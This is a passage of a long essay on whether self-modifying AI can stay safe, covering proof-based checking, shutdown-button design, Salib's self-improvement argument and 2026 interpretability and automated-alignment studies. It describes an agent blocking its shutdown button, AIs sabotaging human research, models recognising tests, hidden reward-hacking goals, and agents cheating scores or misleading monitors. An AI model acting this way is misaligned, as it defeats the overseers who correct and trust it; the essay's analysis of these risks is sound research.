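The method never accepts an unsafe rule if the description of the river is correct, but it may reject a safe one. Suppose another rule is safe only because heavy rain never falls on two days in a row. If the groups record only the water level, the arrows will show a route to overflow that the river never takes, and the method will reject the rule.

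Steinhardt's second option, for less convenient cases, was to demand a proof of safety with every proposed change. This would rule out changes that are safe but not provably so, but he did not think the loss would matter much.

His specification has problems of its own, though he meant it only as an illustration. It allows the new program to do any amount of damage before step N. It also rejects a faster routine that makes the same choices as the old one, because their utilities would be equal.

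Fallenstein objected on different grounds, noting that MIRI's work had begun by requiring a proof with each change, and that this requirement leads to the Löbian obstacle. Steinhardt trusted the arrangement because he believed that a change with a proof of safety is safe, but the AI cannot prove that this holds for the proofs its successors will use.

Fallenstein also thought existing verification tools addressed the wrong sort of question. They can show that a loop will end because a counter drops by one on each pass, but not that each program in a long line of successors will reason correctly about the next.

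Steinhardt was not persuaded. He said every concrete case he knew from his work in AI and program verification suggested the opposite, and he asked for an example of a real system that would face the obstacle. Fallenstein could offer only simplified mathematical models, because nobody could yet write down any self-rewriting general AI.

Another participant proposed a test case in which a robot arm bakes cakes in a box that also contains a red button that kills a puppy when pressed. A safety module vetoes any action that has more than a negligible chance of pressing the button or whose result it can't predict. The planning program can also rewrite the AI's code, subject to the same veto. Suppose it proposes replacing a slow sorting method with a faster one.

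Steinhardt's approach handles this change easily because the specification is exact. Both methods must return the same list in the same order. A new planner is harder to approve, but the module doesn't have to approve in advance everything it might do. It can allow the planner to run and keep vetoing dangerous actions one at a time. This protects the puppy as long as the planner can't alter the module and the module can still predict what the arm will do.

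Fallenstein's problem returns when the planner tries to improve the module too, or when its plans become too clever for the module to predict. The module then vetoes nearly everything, so the AI stays safe but stops improving. Steinhardt's method therefore suits an AI that improves its parts under a fixed checker, but does not show how an AI could safely replace that checker with a better one.

### A button that has to survive every rewrite

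At the October meeting, Yudkowsky had posed a problem that tests the same approach. He asked for a self-modifying agent that keeps a working shutdown button through all its rewrites.

Steinhardt suggested running the agent on a machine that reads one particular input every thousand instructions and stops if the input is 1. Programmers could build and verify this stopping rule for any algorithm. Yudkowsky objected that the rule would belong to the machine, not to the agent. An agent that wanted to stack red blocks as high as possible would end up with a lower stack if it stopped, so it would build itself a new machine without the rule as soon as it could.

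Steinhardt then put the rule into the agent's goal, so that the agent would maximise its utility subject to always shutting down when the signal came. This agent would keep the rule in every successor, because dropping it would violate its goal. Yudkowsky asked what the agent would do if it saw someone reaching for the button, and Steinhardt agreed that it would put its hand in the way.

The agent in this second version meets its specification because it would shut down if the signal came, but it makes sure the signal never comes. A proof would still confirm that each successor had the required property, and readable code would help only if somebody noticed that the specification omitted the agent's influence over the button. Steinhardt thought researchers should first solve the easier problems that the full one depended on, such as how to describe an agent that is part of its own environment.

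### A billion small changes

Fallenstein used a thought experiment about Steinhardt himself to try to identify the disagreement. Suppose a computer simulates Steinhardt's brain in enough detail that the simulation thinks as he does. The simulated Steinhardt wants to become superintelligent without changing his values, and plans to make billions of mostly small changes to himself, checking each one with careful but imperfect human reasoning.

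Fallenstein expected one of two outcomes. He might make the changes and end up with very different values, or stop functioning. Or he might work out how much confidence he needed in each change, realise he could not reach it, and give up long before the billionth. Formally verified proof was the only method he knew that could provide enough confidence for most of the changes.

The argument depends on how small risks add up. If each change has a chance p of doing fatal and lasting damage, and the chances are independent, the AI survives n changes with probability

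(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

where e is about 2.718. The approximation is very good when p is small. If the AI can catch and reverse some of the faults, only the remaining share counts towards p.

| Changes | Risk of a fatal fault in each | Faults caught and reversed | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in a million | None | 37% |
| 1 billion | 1 in a million | None | Practically zero |
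| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | None | 99% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% |

For a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion changes, the risk of a fatal error in each change can be no higher than about 10^−11, which is 0.01 divided by a billion. Nobody could establish such a low risk by testing changes one at a time, since it would take hundreds of billions of trials. A proof checker might achieve a risk that low, but only for the property in the specification.

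Catching faults helps as much as preventing them. An AI that reverses 999 faults out of every 1,000 can make a thousand times as many changes for the same total risk. Steinhardt believed that some kind of reasoning closer to human thought than to formal logic would be safe enough for self-modification, and this calculation shows one way he could be right. He also said that an agent would probably not last long anyway if a single wrong prediction could throw it into disarray.

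Another participant replied that an ordinary mistake affects one decision, while a mistake about how to make decisions affects every later one. Someone who is usually right about individual decisions can do well overall, but an AI that rewrites its decision-making has to get the rewrite right.

The count n should include only changes that could damage the AI's goals undetected. Many small changes, such as a new sorting method, have exact specifications and carry almost no risk to the goals once somebody has verified them. The risk p can also vary from one change to the next. If the first change carries a risk of 1 per cent and each later one carries a tenth less than the one before, the risks never add up to more than 10 per cent, so the AI has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving any number of changes.

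### When errors are not independent

The formula gives the wrong answer if faults share a cause. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the checker is excellent and lets through one fatal change in a billion, and a 10 per cent chance that it has a blind spot and lets through one in 100,000. The average risk is still about one in a million per change, but the AI now survives a million changes about 90 per cent of the time rather than 37 per cent. Nearly all the danger comes from the possible blind spot, which would reduce the chance of survival to e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

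For a given average risk, then, shared errors make survival more likely, but they also make extra checks much less useful. Suppose an AI makes a million changes, 1,000 of which contain a fatal fault, and two checkers examine each change. Each checker misses one fault in a thousand on average. If they miss faults independently, both will miss a given fault only one time in a million, and the AI has a 99.9 per cent chance of survival. If they always miss the same faults, the second check adds nothing, and the chance falls to 37 per cent. An AI that checks its changes with a copy of itself risks this second outcome.

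A change may also damage the checker. Suppose that an intact checker catches practically every fault, but that one change in a million disables it without anyone noticing. Ordinary fatal faults also occur once in a million changes, and now nothing catches them. If both kinds of damage occur independently, the chance of survival is

(1 + np) × e^(−np)

The 1 in the bracket covers the case in which the checker stays intact, and the np covers the case in which it fails but no fatal fault follows. The chance of avoiding a fatal fault is therefore 74 per cent over a million changes and 0.05 per cent over ten million. If the checker stayed intact and caught 99.9 per cent of faults, the chance over ten million changes would be 99 per cent. This is a strong reason to hold the checker to a higher standard than the rest of the AI.

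### The demand for getting it right first time

In 2018, a writer sympathetic to MIRI's research revived the argument for proof in an online essay about "zero-shot reasoning". This is the ability to get something right on the first attempt, however new or complicated, and to have good reason to be confident in the result. Someone with this ability could write an operating system as complex as Windows without ever running the code, and it would have no serious bugs.

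People already come close to this in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm an argument of any length. The essayist wanted researchers to extend the method to real-world plans. This would require a formal account of things people do by instinct, such as deciding when a simplified theory like Newton's mechanics is safe to use, or how far to trust their own reasoning.

The essayist did not think that extreme care could take the place of proof, because careful people still have blind spots. Imagine a plan with 20 parts, each apparently 99.9 per cent certain to work. The whole plan seems to have a 98 per cent chance of success. But if three of the parts really have only an 80 per cent chance, because of cases that nobody considered, the true figure is

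0.999^17 × 0.8^3 ≈ 50 per cent.

With 100 parts and the same proportion of overlooked problems, it would be about 3 per cent. The essayist argued that only something like a proof could show that no case was missing.

A proof holds only within a formal description, which may omit something important, such as temperature in the case of Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit. The essayist accepted that nobody could be completely certain, and wanted a framework in which a machine could check whether a line of reasoning was sound.

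The essayist gave only a 20 per cent chance that researchers would need such a framework before building the first useful artificial general intelligence (AGI). The estimate rose to 85 per cent for an AI that was to improve itself within a year to near the limits of what is possible, and be known to be safe.

### Whether a test would reveal the fault

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a formal proof before each change was generally unnecessary. He did not expect powerful AIs to have a single explicit utility function that a small error could turn into something dangerous. If a change made a component worse, the AI would usually just perform less well, and it would notice this and undo the change. He acknowledged that this approach would fail badly if a change altered the AI's behaviour drastically.

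He cited OpenAI Five, a group of AI players for the computer game Dota 2. A bug had penalised them for reaching level 25, but they still played well. This shows that a mistake in what an AI learns to pursue can be fairly harmless. It is weaker evidence that the AI would find the mistake. The players were right to avoid level 25 given the rewards they received, and only someone who knew what the developers had intended could recognise the penalty as a bug.

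Shah also suggested that an AI could test a change on a copy of itself in a sandbox. Before deciding whether to adopt the change, the AI would give the copy a range of problems, including some where it expected the change to do harm. A participant in the 2013 discussion had proposed a similar design that runs each successor in simulation and searches for situations where it behaves differently from the original. These methods do not require the AI to prove anything about its successor's reasoning, so they avoid the Löbian obstacle, but they depend on the simulations including the situations that matter.

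Another participant asked whether this would work for changes to the way an AI evaluates its changes. Eurisko had damaged itself in a way that required Lenat to notice the fault and restart the program. Two faults may also cancel each other out, so that repairing one makes things worse. Shah replied that the AI would see the effect immediately, and would either restore the old version or look for the second fault.

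The participant then described a fault that would have no such visible effect. An AI considers a change that it believes will affect its actions but not its values. It reasons that if the change leads to bad actions, its future self will be disappointed and correct them. But the change also alters what disappoints it, so its future self never corrects them. An AI might also accept a long series of changes, each seemingly worth its small risk, without seeing that the policy of accepting them was likely to end in disaster.

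Shah thought these examples portrayed the AI as much less sensible than a person. He was confident that he could make a better human if he had a tool for modifying people that he understood reasonably well and could test first. The other participant would probably use a dial for intelligence, but saw significant risks even in that, such as a higher chance of brain cancer. He or she would probably not use a tool that moved individual cells around, because its consequences would be too hard to foresee. Shah replied that a sensible person would either not use such a tool or do a great deal of research first.

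They traced their disagreement to whether an AI would understand the risks of modifying itself before it became able to do so. Shah expected the ability to emerge in an AI that could already reason well about how its parts fitted together. Such an AI would realise that a change might affect its ability to correct mistakes, and would be very careful. The other participant suspected that safe self-modification required a complicated theory, and that an AI could become able to rewrite itself before it realised that it needed one. Neither had evidence from a real system. The essayist shared the other participant's suspicion but was unsure how complex a change would have to be before the danger arose.

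The essayist worried less about random changes of goal than about "daemons", parts of an AI that come to pursue aims of their own. A daemon might find a small, unnoticed bug and use it to take control. Shah doubted that formal reasoning would prevent this, because researchers were most confident that daemons would arise in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that already has strong mathematical guarantees. Shah thought the problem needed separate research, and the essayist agreed that proof alone would not solve it.

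They also disagreed about how much time there would be to correct mistakes. The essayist imagined an AI doing the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking within hours and revising its plans millions or billions of times. Each revision would have to avoid introducing a critical error. Shah gave this scenario almost no chance with the first AGI. He expected slower progress, with people correcting the AI along the way and using earlier AIs to help them.

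The pace of changes matters because people can reverse a bad change only if they find it in time and the AI still lets them. If each change has a one-in-a-million risk of damaging the AI, an AI that makes a thousand changes between reviews has a 99.9 per cent chance of reaching the next review undamaged. With a million changes, the chance is 37 per cent.

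## 2023 to 2026: when the thing being changed is a set of learned weights

The people who argued about proof in 2013 and 2018 mostly pictured an AI that edits its own code. The most capable AIs of the following years were neural networks, and reading a network's code reveals little about what the network will do.

The program that runs a large language model can fit in a few hundred lines of code. It turns text into lists of numbers, then multiplies them by the weights and adds up the results, repeating these two steps through many layers until it has a score for every possible next word. The same program can answer questions about chemistry or produce gibberish, depending on the weights. A large model has billions of weights, and neither people nor the model can tell what it will do by looking through them.

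Developers usually change a model by training it further. For each example, the training procedure calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would make the desired answer more or less likely, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that makes that answer more likely. Nobody chooses the new value of any weight, and developers find out what the model has learned mostly by trying it out.

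*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which an AI learned an unintended goal from a simple reward. Researchers trained the AI in a virtual world, where it earned a reward for each locked chest it opened. Each chest took one key, and there were always more chests than keys. They then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. It still collected every key before opening the last chest. The AI had been rewarded only for opening chests, but it had learned to value keys at least as much.

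A stored copy can reveal changes to a written utility function, but it helps little with learned weights. A network has no separate utility function to store, and ordinary training alters nearly every weight, so a comparison would only show that almost everything had changed.

### An AI with reason not to build a successor

Alignment means giving an AI the goals its makers intend. The 2023 online post *If alignment is hard then so is self improvement* argues that if alignment is hard for people, it is also hard for an AI trying to build a more capable successor. A successor with different goals would work against the AI that built it. An AI that understands this and cannot verify its successor's goals should therefore leave itself as it is. The post concludes that a misaligned AI would not rapidly improve itself out of human control unless it could solve alignment first.

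Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, had made a longer version of the argument, first posted in May 2023. He considers several ways the AI might try to keep its goals. In one example, an AI earned rewards in training for making paper clips and learned to value bending metal into that shape. It gives its successor the same reward function. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster than bending them, and comes to value casting. The successor does better on the reward function, but the first AI cares about bending, so it has built a powerful competitor for metal.

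To pass on its actual goal, the first AI would have to find that goal in its own weights, where it is spread across billions of numbers. It could make exact copies of itself instead, but if its goal is to bend as much metal as it can, each copy will aim to do the bending itself. Or it could keep its weights and run them on faster hardware. Salib considers this fairly safe for the AI, though the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

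Salib argues that whether an AI stops improving itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so, and to align a successor. If it can align successors by the time it can build them, it has no reason to pause. If it can improve itself before it recognises the danger, it will do so for a while and then stop.

Salib expects an AI to recognise the danger of self-improvement first, then become able to improve itself, and only later learn to align the improved system with its own goals. To recognise the danger, it only has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself, it must also know enough about machine learning to advance the state of the art. Alignment comes last because most ways of building a more capable system would not preserve the AI's goals. He therefore predicts that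 progress will level off once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

The ranking fits what people can do, since most can follow the argument about dangerous AI, few can build a better AI, and none has solved alignment. But people's behavior also casts some doubt on the prediction, because many understand the danger and build more capable AI anyway.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues the opposite: an AI that can improve itself probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. It might learn to edit its own weights, or build a more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. Either would remove the obstacle Salib's argument depends on.

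### Why it might go ahead anyway

The post assumes that an AI would want a guarantee before building a successor, but an AI that maximises expected utility would only need a good enough chance of success. Suppose it expects to achieve 5 per cent of what it wants if it stays as it is, 60 per cent with an aligned successor and nothing with a misaligned one. It should build the successor if the chance of alignment is above 5/60, or about 8 per cent. If it could achieve 50 per cent by staying as it is, that chance would have to be above about 83 per cent. The argument for restraint works best for an AI that is already doing well or can afford to wait. Salib points out that developers tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive, and an AI that expects this has little to gain from waiting.

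Some AIs may not care whether their goals survive. One commenter on the post imagined an AI that wants as much intelligence in the universe as possible and would build a smarter successor even if the successor destroyed it. Another noted that people take up spiritual practices or drugs to change what they value. Neither example shows that an AI that does care would be wrong to hold back. But if there are many AIs, restraint by most of them might achieve little, because one that doesn't care and can build successors could still go ahead.

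Somebody could also ask a narrowly focused AI to improve machine-learning software without the AI recognising that the software is its own. Salib agrees that such systems would be a serious danger, but he does not count this as self-improvement, because a system with no idea of its own goals is not pursuing them. His definition saves the argument by excluding these cases, even though the resulting successor would be no less capable. For more sophisticated systems, he notes that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, could explain why one AI should fear another. That is weak evidence about behaviour, because a model that can explain an argument on request may still ignore it when given a training job.

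Competition could push even a cautious AI to improve itself if it expects a less cautious one to overtake it. Salib thinks AIs could resist this pressure better than people can, because there may be only a few of them at first and they might make binding plans by showing each other their code. They might also sabotage human research to stop people from building stronger systems. But Salib notes that showing code only helps if the other side can understand it. If AIs could read each other's weights well enough to trust a promise, they could probably read a successor's weights too, and would then have no reason to hold back. Exact copies of one AI could predict each other without reading any weights, but models from rival companies could not.

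Finally, the AI might change only parts that have nothing to do with its goals. A commenter argued that this is easier than alignment from scratch, because the AI already has the right goals and only has to avoid changing them. Another asked how the AI could know which parts were safe to change without knowing where its goals were. This is a good objection to editing weights, since a single weight may contribute to many different behaviours. It hardly applies to writing a faster version of the program that runs the weights, because the new version only has to give the same outputs as before. An agent can also improve its scaffold without changing the weights.

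This last reply leaves the largest gap in the argument, because an AI could become much faster and better equipped without retraining. It would face Salib's problem only if it retrained to improve its judgement, when it would have to find out how the new weights had affected its goals.

### Proofs about networks

Formal verification works on neural networks, within limits. A verifier starts with a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can take. If the final range satisfies the specification, the network meets it for every input in the starting range.

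These ranges quickly become too wide. For example, a tiny network might take an input x between 0 and 1. One part computes a = x, another computes b = x, and the output is a − b, which is always 0. The network therefore meets a specification that the output never exceeds 0.5. But a verifier that tracks only the ranges of a and b, each from 0 to 1, can't rule out an output of 1, so it can't confirm that the network meets the specification.

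It can get a better answer by splitting the input's range into thirds and treating each third separately. Within each third, a and b differ by at most 1/3, so the output is at most 1/3 and the network passes. This takes three calculations for one input, but 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, for a hundred inputs each split into thirds.

Better methods avoid much of this splitting. Researchers have mostly applied them to networks with up to millions of weights, such as image classifiers, and to properties such as "a tiny change to the picture doesn't change the label". The largest language models have thousands of times as many weights. Verifying them would also require a specification, and nobody knows how to write "does not deceive its users" as a statement about ranges of numbers.

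An explanation of the network can replace some of the brute force. Someone who notices that a and b are copies of the same number can cancel them and prove in one line that the output is 0. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, have written short proofs like this for very small networks trained on toy tasks, such as finding the largest of a few numbers. A better explanation allows a shorter proof. Where part of a network has no neat explanation, the proof has to allow for the worst that part could do, and if there are many such parts, these allowances can add up and make the guarantee worthless.

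Inspection also has a theoretical limit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant behaviour in it that no efficient inspection will detect.

### Words the model does not say

Researchers who want to check a large model therefore look for weaker evidence than proof. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the text. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) translates activations into words with a method called the Jacobian lens.

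For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change to the activations h would affect the activations in the final layer, both at the same point in the text and at later points. They average this effect over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)

Multiplying the current activations by J and then applying the model's last step gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activations generally make the model more likely to output, even if it doesn't output them this time.

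This lets developers compare a model before and after training. Gurnee and colleagues examined four versions of one model, starting with an ordinary baseline. The second had trained on documents about how to cheat at programming tasks, and the third had then learned to cheat through trial and error. The fourth had also received safety training, after which it behaved well in chat-like evaluations but still misbehaved in some longer programming tasks.

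The researchers gave all four versions 40 ordinary programming requests, including one for a function to validate credit-card numbers. They made each reply begin with "I" and read the activations at that point. For the credit-card request, the baseline's top words included "code" and "request", while the other three versions had "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Across all 40 requests, the baseline showed almost no such words. Safety training made these words rarer but did not remove them, so the lens revealed a fault that the chat evaluations had missed.

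Another model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" ranked among its top 25 words even when the prompt was to multiply 17 by 23. They never ranked that high in a version of the model without the hidden goal.

A third experiment casts doubt on behavioural tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials, but often remarked that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed from its activations the directions that the lens associates with words such as "fake" and "fictional". After that, it mentioned a test in 3 per cent of trials, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in most trials, often on ethical grounds. But some of its good behaviour had depended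 on recognising the test, so if a successor can also recognise tests, passing them may be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

The lens can also help explain why a change worked. Gurnee and colleagues trained a smaller model to give principled answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The model then became more honest in tasks without any interruption, and its score for dishonest reporting fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the directions for the ethical words that training had added, the score rose to 0.22, so most of the improvement had evidently come from those additions. On a second honesty test, removing them undid only part of the gain.

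However, the lens shows only ideas that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. In the layers where it works best, about 25 of its directions are typically active at once, and they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all misaligned thinking passes through these directions, and suggest that well-practised misbehaviour might not. They also knew what faults to look for in the two models with planted goals. If an AI used the lens to choose among many possible successors, it would tend to favour those whose faults the lens cannot show.

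### What a model can report about itself

A model would need such tools less if it could observe its own workings. Its statements about them are poor evidence that it can, because its training data includes many human descriptions of thinking, which it can imitate. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing a model's activations in a known way and asking the model whether it detected the change.

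To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey asked the model to talk about dust, recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, identified the concept, and reported the injection before the word appeared. Once the word had appeared, the model could have read it in its own output.

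Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials across 50 words at the most favourable layer and strength of injection. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. The injected patterns did not increase its rate of "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so they did not simply make it more inclined to agree. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied noticing anything, then added that the ocean remained calm. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

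A model's internal activity may also contain information that its answers leave out. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of Qwen-32B, an open model. The model nearly always denied that anything had happened, although its middle layers contained a clear signal that weakened towards the output. After it was given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. It was much worse at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17 for nine equally likely concepts.

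Both experiments tested whether models can detect a change in their activations, which are temporary, but an AI that wants to check a retrained successor has to know what the new weights will do. A model's weights affect every word it produces, but they are not part of the text it reads. Even if it can open the file that contains them, it needs the same tools as an outsider to make sense of them. In the Qwen experiment, outsiders learned more about the injection by examining the middle layers than from the model's own answers.

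Lindsey cites earlier evidence that models can partly predict their own behaviour and identify tendencies they acquired in training. They therefore have some indirect knowledge of what their weights do, though it is less clear how far this goes beyond what an outsider could learn by testing them. This knowledge also concerns their current weights, and even perfect knowledge of those would not let a model predict how another round of training would change them.

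### AI researchers that repair other models

An AI can still try a change and test the result, as human researchers do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it on a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents could see and build on each other's results.

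The score came from three to five public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, for each fault. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model's score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the fraction is 0.3/0.6, or one half. A method's overall score was the geometric mean of its fractions, found by multiplying the n fractions together and taking the nth root. Fractions of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method had to make progress on every benchmark to score above 0. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

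The agents knew which benchmarks they were working on but never saw the test questions. Another benchmark was hidden from them entirely, and on it the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues then chose a method for each fault and tested it with Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The repaired models did better in almost every comparison, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvement did not carry over in this way when the agents optimised for a single benchmark.

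Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for every fault. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

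In a final experiment, the AI doing the repairs was slightly less capable than the model it was changing. Claude Sonnet 5 had to produce training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had about 2,400 examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. The 65 per cent is weaker evidence than the earlier Petri results because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri audit itself, which the earlier searches had not used.

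Sonnet 5 helped align a more capable model without showing the reluctance that Salib predicted. His argument concerns an AI that wants its successor to share its own goals, whereas Sonnet 5 was carrying out an assignment, so the result does not refute him. It matters more for the order in which he expects AI to gain abilities. If testing is good enough to align a stronger model, an AI could align its successors as soon as it could build them, and would have no reason to pause. Salib regards that as good news for people, who could use the same methods first.

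These experiments didn't require anyone to read the weights, but they did need checks for cheating on the scores. One monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read each method's code before training, and another looked for cheating afterwards. The second found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Chen and colleagues did not report any method from these attempts as a success. But the researcher and the monitor were the same model, so the count may omit tricks that both would miss. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

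Their tests also cover only faults that somebody has already learned to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks, whose answers people judge poorly. AI agents doing this research could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, containing an error that neither they nor their supervisors notice, even if none of the agents intends harm. A more capable successor might also have a fault that was too rare or mild in earlier models for anyone to have written a benchmark for it, and then the agents would have no score to improve.

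## 2020 to 2026: whether skill at checking grows with skill at writing

Chen and colleagues relied on an AI monitor to read the code their agents wrote. If such monitors improve as fast as the models that write code, people may not need to read the code themselves or demand proofs about it.

The case for relying on AI checkers starts from the fact that checking a change is often easier than inventing it. An engineer may take a week to find a faster sorting method but only ten minutes to confirm that it sorts. An AI that can invent a change should therefore be more than able to check one. It can also put far more effort into checking than into writing, by running tests, looking for counterexamples and attempting proofs.

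A more capable AI can also read code that people can't. Massalin had to work out why the four-instruction signum program was correct after the search had found it, but a reader who already knew every trick with the carry flag might see why at a glance. An AI also doesn't tire when reading long programs. And since the AI writes the code, it can favour changes that it knows how to check, as Steinhardt suggested. If all this is right, the limit on safe changes rises with the AI's capability, and isn't set by human understanding or formal proof. Amodei supposed something similar in 2013 when he said that an AI could understand a vision module that people could not read.

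This argument holds only if skill at checking grows at least as fast as the difficulty of the code the AI proposes. The gains that make an AI better at checking code also lead it to propose harder code. Suppose an AI can reliably check code up to difficulty 100 on some scale, and proposes code of difficulty 60. If each generation can check code 10 per cent harder than the last, but proposes code 15 per cent harder, then after twelve generations the AI will be proposing code harder than it can reliably check.

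The AI could then refuse any change above its limit, and it would stay safe while improving more slowly. But it would have to know where the limit was, because if it overestimated its ability to check code, it would approve changes it had not understood.

### A solved puzzle and a safe program

Checking a sudoku solution is clearly easier than finding one. In a 4 by 4 puzzle, every row, column and 2 by 2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4 once. Filling in the grid may take a lot of trial and error. Checking a finished grid means looking at 4 rows, 4 columns and 4 blocks, 12 in all. A 9 by 9 grid has 27 to look at. As grids get larger, the work of checking grows slowly, while every known method of solving them can take exponentially longer.

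A fault in a program can be much easier to confirm than to find. If somebody claims that the agent's faster routine chooses wrongly in a particular situation, anyone can check the claim by running the routine on that situation, though finding the situation may have taken a month.

But whoever approves a self-modification usually has to establish that no situation leads to a wrong choice. Without a proof or an exhaustive trial, the checker has to search for a bad situation and give up at some point. This is like solving a puzzle rather than marking someone's solution, and there may be nothing to find, so the checker can easily end up doing harder work than the writer did.

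Whether checking is easier than finding therefore depends on the property. Short evidence that anyone can confirm is enough to show that a particular input crashes the program, or that a new version is faster on a set of recorded situations. Showing that no input crashes the program takes short evidence only if somebody has found a short proof, and with proof-carrying code the writer has to find it. A more capable AI may be better at finding such proofs, but that doesn't follow from the general observation that checking is easier than finding.

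### Models that check their own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the asymmetry. They had a language model answer each question 128 times and then judge each of its answers. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers. If 60 per cent of all its answers are right, and 70 per cent of those it accepts are right, the gap is 10 points. The relative gap divides this by the share of all its answers that are wrong, which gives 10/40, or 25 per cent. Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each question and then average the results. If the gap is zero, the model can learn nothing from its own checks.

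On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap with nearly any method of checking, although they could solve some of the problems. Among larger models, the result depended on the method. When a model had to reason about an answer before scoring it, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model. This is good evidence for the optimistic view, though the absolute gap showed no such trend.

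Song and colleagues then had models check one another. The gap grew when only the checker was stronger and shrank when only the writer was stronger, because stronger writers' mistakes were harder to detect. In a self-improving AI both change at once, so whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on which effect is larger.

The sudoku result was less expected. On 288 of the 4 by 4 puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion weights, was right 8.8 per cent of the time, but about 25.8 per cent of the answers it accepted were right. The version with 7 billion weights was right 2.1 per cent of the time, and checking its answers did not raise that figure. Checking a solution means looking through twelve groups of four numbers, which is easy in theory, but the smaller model could not do it. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training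 but very little checked sudoku. By the same reasoning, an AI might review ordinary software well but be poor at reviewing the novel code that a self-improving system would produce.

On 3,610 trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every model. Song and colleagues reasoned that a model's training data either included the fact or didn't, so having the model check its answer doesn't help.

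They also repeatedly trained models on their own accepted answers. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The models became more likely to give a correct answer on one attempt, but less likely to find one in many attempts. They had probably rejected some rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. An AI that improves only by its own judgement apparently runs out of things to learn unless something outside it, such as the result of running a program, supplies new information.

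The trivia result looks different in a newer study. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. When further training on unrelated facts made them forget, they lost the ability to produce the answer before the ability to recognise it. In most of the models the gap closed once they had seen a fact often enough, so a test of very familiar or very obscure facts would miss it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash similarly recognised correct share prices and basketball scores from sparsely recorded years more often than they could supply them.

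Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers for the models to judge, whereas Song and colleagues had models judge their own. This difference may matter for self-checking, because a model that gave a wrong answer has already treated it as plausible.

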